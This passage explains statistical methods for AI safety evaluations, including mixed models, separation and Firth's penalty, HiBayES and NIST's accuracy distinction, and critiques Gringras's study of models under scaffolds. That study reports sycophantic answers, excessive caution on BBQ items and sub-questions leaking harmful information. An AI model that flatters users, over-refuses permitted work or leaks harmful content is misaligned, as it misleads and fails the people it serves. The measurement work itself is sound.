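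The intercept can mislead in the same way. If the average rate is 10% and σ is 2, a scenario with u = 0 has a rate of about 3%, because a minority of dangerous scenarios raises the average. To report an overall rate from a mixed model, the evaluator has to average the predicted rates over the distribution of u.

The average across scenarios is usually the relevant quantity for a release decision, since it determines how many harmful responses users will receive. The odds ratio within a scenario is more useful for studying how a prompt change affects a given request.

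### Where a random-effects model misleads

A random intercept lets scenarios differ in how dangerous they are, but it assumes that a configuration changes the log-odds by the same amount in every scenario. If the configurations share scenarios and the effect varies between them, the standard errors are too small. Suppose two configurations have equal average rates, the correlation between repeats is 0.3, and the scenarios' true rates under the two configurations have a correlation of 0.8. At the 0.05 level, the linear version of this model then gives a false positive about 9% of the time with five runs per scenario, and about 22% of the time with twenty.

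The remedy is a random slope, a second random term that lets the configuration's effect vary between scenarios. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used mixed models to analyse results on two safety benchmarks. It reported odds ratios and included an interaction between modality and search use. The formula it gives has a random intercept for each prompt but no random slopes, so its intervals are probably too narrow if, for example, search helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

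The random effects must also be unrelated to the configuration. If configuration A were tested on the more provocative scenarios, a random-intercept model would attribute part of their effect to A. When a random effect has only four or five levels, such as four benchmarks, the data contain little information about its variance.

Choosing a suitable regression model doesn't make up for an unsuitable outcome variable. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had several language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 papers and analyzed the answers with a random intercept for each paper. It used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference while correcting for the number of comparisons, and found no significant difference between four of the models and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But the outcome in its equation is the response itself, so the analysis as written compares how often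 the models say yes. Two models can say yes equally often while disagreeing about many papers.

### When a configuration has no harmful runs

If a configuration has no harmful runs, its observed log-odds are minus infinity. The fit keeps improving as the coefficient becomes more negative, so no best estimate exists, a problem called separation. Software often stops after a fixed number of steps and reports an arbitrary, large negative coefficient, sometimes without a warning.

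The Wald test then fails. Suppose harm occurs in 50 of 100 runs under one configuration and in none of 100 under the other. If the software stops at a coefficient of −20, the standard error is about 2,200 and the Wald p-value is 0.99, although any reasonable test should detect a difference this large. Interaction terms make separation more likely because they divide the runs into smaller groups. In the study by Lee described earlier, Claude never supported any request and GPT supported certain requests every time, so an interaction between model and request would have several infinite coefficients.

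David Firth's penalty, from 1993, gives finite estimates. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the method maximises

log-likelihood + ½ × ln det I(β)

where I(β) is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. As a predicted rate approaches zero, the information about its log-odds also approaches zero, and the penalty term goes to minus infinity. The best estimate therefore stays finite.

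For two configurations and no other factors, Firth's method is the same as adding half a run to each cell. With 0 harmful runs out of 20 against 4 out of 20, the odds ratio is again 11. The penalty pulls the predicted rates towards 50%, to 2.4% and 21.4%, which is equivalent to about five harmful runs in total instead of the four observed. This matters more when harm is rare and the regression has many small groups. For intervals, the penalised likelihood is better than the Wald formula, which assumes that the uncertainty is symmetrical.

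A weak prior works in a similar way. The evaluator could give the log odds ratio a normal prior centred on zero, so that extreme values are possible but need evidence. For 0 harmful runs out of 20 against 4 out of 20, the most probable odds ratio is about 11 if the prior's standard deviation is 2.5, and about 5 if it is 1.5. Both priors are defensible, and four harmful runs are too few to show which is better.

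### Hierarchical Bayesian models: HiBayES

Researchers at AISI combined priors and random effects in a framework and software package for evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, use hierarchical models in which questions belong to benchmarks and benchmarks to broader domains. Their simplest model, for one AI model tested in several domains, is essentially

correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

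log-odds of pⱼ = αⱼ, with αⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The domains share μ and σ, so each domain's estimate moves somewhat towards the others. This partial pooling most affects domains with few questions. The model produces a posterior distribution for each rate, usually summarised by the narrowest interval that contains 95% of the probability.

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average weights every question equally and would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model weights the two domains equally and puts overall performance midway between them, at roughly two thirds. Luettgau and colleagues present this as a correction, but the two figures measure different things.

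The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The hierarchical model found the same two differences as ordinary t-tests. Neither analysis has a term for individual questions, so neither gains the precision available from testing both AI models on the same questions.

The third example is closer to many safety evaluations. Four AI models attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with up to ten repeats per task and various levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the agents succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model can't produce that pattern unless its other terms account for it, so the researchers used a beta-binomial:

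successes ~ Binomial(n, θ), with θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Each task has its own success rate θ, and when φ is small, most of these rates are near 0 or 100%. The intra-cluster correlation, which here is the correlation between repeats of the same task, equals 1/(1 + φ). The beta-binomial model scored much better than the binomial on a measure of expected accuracy on new data. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

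The comparison of fits is weaker evidence about reasoning effort than it looks. The null model left out reasoning effort and was also binomial, so the better-fitting model could have fit better just because it allowed for tasks that always succeed or always fail. A beta-binomial model without reasoning effort would have been a fairer comparison.

Luettgau and colleagues say that their framework is reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute adds on its *HiBayES* web page that the framework can reduce the amount of data needed, and that it extends to more AI models "without requiring statistical adjustments". The examples don't test the claim about small samples, because the first two have at least 257 questions per benchmark and the third has 11,650 attempts in total. None of them uses simulated data with a known answer.

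The priors would also matter far more in a small evaluation. In the first example, the prior for σ puts 95% of its weight below 0.2, which implies that domains have very similar log-odds, but the two domains differ by 1.8. Thousands of answers are enough to override the prior, but with 20 questions per domain it would shrink the gap from 37 percentage points to roughly 2. A safety evaluator who copied these settings could conclude that a dangerous domain was no worse than a harmless one.

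The framework's rule for comparing two AI models has a similar weakness. Under this rule, the models are different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, and inconclusive otherwise. The test for a difference is strict. When the intervals are independent and equally wide, non-overlap corresponds to a p-value below about 0.006. The test for equivalence is much too lenient. Harm in 4 of 20 runs gives an interval of roughly 8% to 42%, which contains the interval for 100 of 1,000 runs (about 8.3% to 12%). These two configurations would count as equivalent only because 20 runs are too few to give a narrow interval. Calculating an interval for the difference and comparing it with a margin set in advance avoids both problems.

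Partial pooling reduces false positives among many comparisons because it pulls extreme estimates toward the mean. The size of the reduction depends on the prior, so partial pooling doesn't give the fixed limit on false positives that Holm's method does.

### Accuracy on a fixed benchmark and beyond it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends mixed models for a different reason. Its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

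Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have the same best estimate but different uncertainty, as with the fixed set of coding problems discussed under repeated runs. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, illustrates this with results from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual error bar, based on the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of AI models therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

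Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. For generalised accuracy, the mixed models gave estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on the mixed models' extra assumptions, which NIST says evaluators can partly check against the data.

The same regression models separate the variance due to differences between questions from the variance due to inconsistent answers to the same question. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. They answered each question more consistently on the task about tables, but its questions varied more in difficulty than those in the task about logical fallacies.

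The estimated difficulties can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

Both quantities have uses in safety work. A developer who wants to know whether a patch stops a fixed list of known attacks needs the rate on that list. Using a mixed model to estimate the rate in the wider population means assuming that the scenarios resemble a random sample from that population, which no software can check. A mixed model fitted to the ten especially provocative scenarios that Souly and colleagues used for the scope sentence could greatly overstate the rate of attacks in general.

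### Six AI models in four set-ups

Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (October 2026 revision) applies most of these methods to a large dataset. He tested six AI models, in the versions available in February 2026, on four benchmarks. These measure social bias (BBQ), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and sycophancy.

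Each AI model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. The other two, the critic and map-reduce, are the scaffolds from his specification curves. Map-reduce splits each task into sub-questions, which the model answers separately before combining the answers. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

Gringras used a logistic regression of the same form as the one at the start, with terms for the scaffold, AI model and benchmark, and standard errors clustered by item. He coded safe answers as 1, so an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of a safe answer. The omnibus Wald test gave a chi-squared of 262.3 with 3 degrees of freedom, which is very strong evidence that the four set-ups don't all have the same rate of safe answers.

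| Set-up | Safe answers | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 0.96 (0.92 to 0.99) | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Critic | 75.0% | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 0.64 (0.61 to 0.68) | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

The odds ratio for map-reduce is 0.69 when calculated directly from the overall rates, compared with 0.64 from the regression. The set-ups had nearly the same mix of AI models and benchmarks, so confounding can't explain much of the gap. Adding terms for strong predictors moves an odds ratio away from 1, just as comparing within scenarios does.

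ReAct and the critic both differ significantly from direct answering (p = 0.017 after Holm's correction). Both are also equivalent to it within the registered margin of 2 points, since the 90% intervals for the differences run from about −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the critic. These results are compatible because the study is large enough to detect differences smaller than the margin. The ReAct difference is significant only when the analysis accounts for the shared items. An interval that treats the answers as independent runs from −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero.

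The equivalence applies only to the average over this mix of benchmarks. On individual benchmarks, only four of the twelve comparisons with direct answering met the 2-point margin. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ items where the passage contains the answer. Such a drop is often a sign of excessive caution.

Both interaction tests were highly significant, with a chi-squared of 493.2 for scaffold by AI model (15 degrees of freedom) and 938.0 for scaffold by benchmark (9 degrees of freedom). The clearest example of an interaction is map-reduce on the sycophancy items. Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% when asked directly to 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change over five AI models was only 0.4 points. Four of the five scored between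 29% and 34% under map-reduce, so the scaffold may be making their answers more alike for reasons unrelated to how sycophantic each model is.

### Answer format, scoring and the choice of regression

Much of the fall in scores under map-reduce may come from the format of the items. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. Gringras ran a version that included the options in every sub-question, using 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. A company that used this scaffold would still see the lower scores, but those scores are poor evidence that the scaffold weakens a model's values.

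A separate experiment with 220 matched items compared multiple-choice with open-ended questions. Scores on the open-ended versions were 4.8 points higher for BBQ and 19.6 points higher for sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-5.2 looked least sycophantic on the multiple-choice questions, but Opus 4.6 did on the open-ended ones. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

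The scoring rule could also reverse a result on its own. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. On one measure of how DeepSeek handled borderline requests, the keyword rule gave a change of −14.2 points and the judge gave +3.6. The rate at which sub-questions leaked harmful information was 39.3% under the keyword rule and 4.4% under the judge. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras checked.

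Gringras registered a mixed model with a random intercept for each item but replaced it with a cluster-robust regression. The saved diagnostics for the mixed model are unavailable, and he didn't fit a matching version, so readers can't compare the two. The mixed model's odds ratio for map-reduce would probably have been further from 1, because it compares answers within an item. The changes in percentage points come from the raw rates, so they don't depend on the choice of model. A different estimator could plausibly have moved the two p-values of 0.017 above 0.05.

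Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, and reports this as a conflict of interest. He tested all six with the same code, prompts and scoring rules, and published the code. Without Opus's results, the fall under map-reduce is 5.6 points and still highly significant, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant (p = 0.16 and 0.086).

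Excluding Opus removes its scores, but Opus also influenced the pipeline, so prompt formats and answer-extraction rules that suit it could still affect how the other five models performed. Gringras rates this remaining risk as medium and asks for an independent replication with a pipeline built using a different model.
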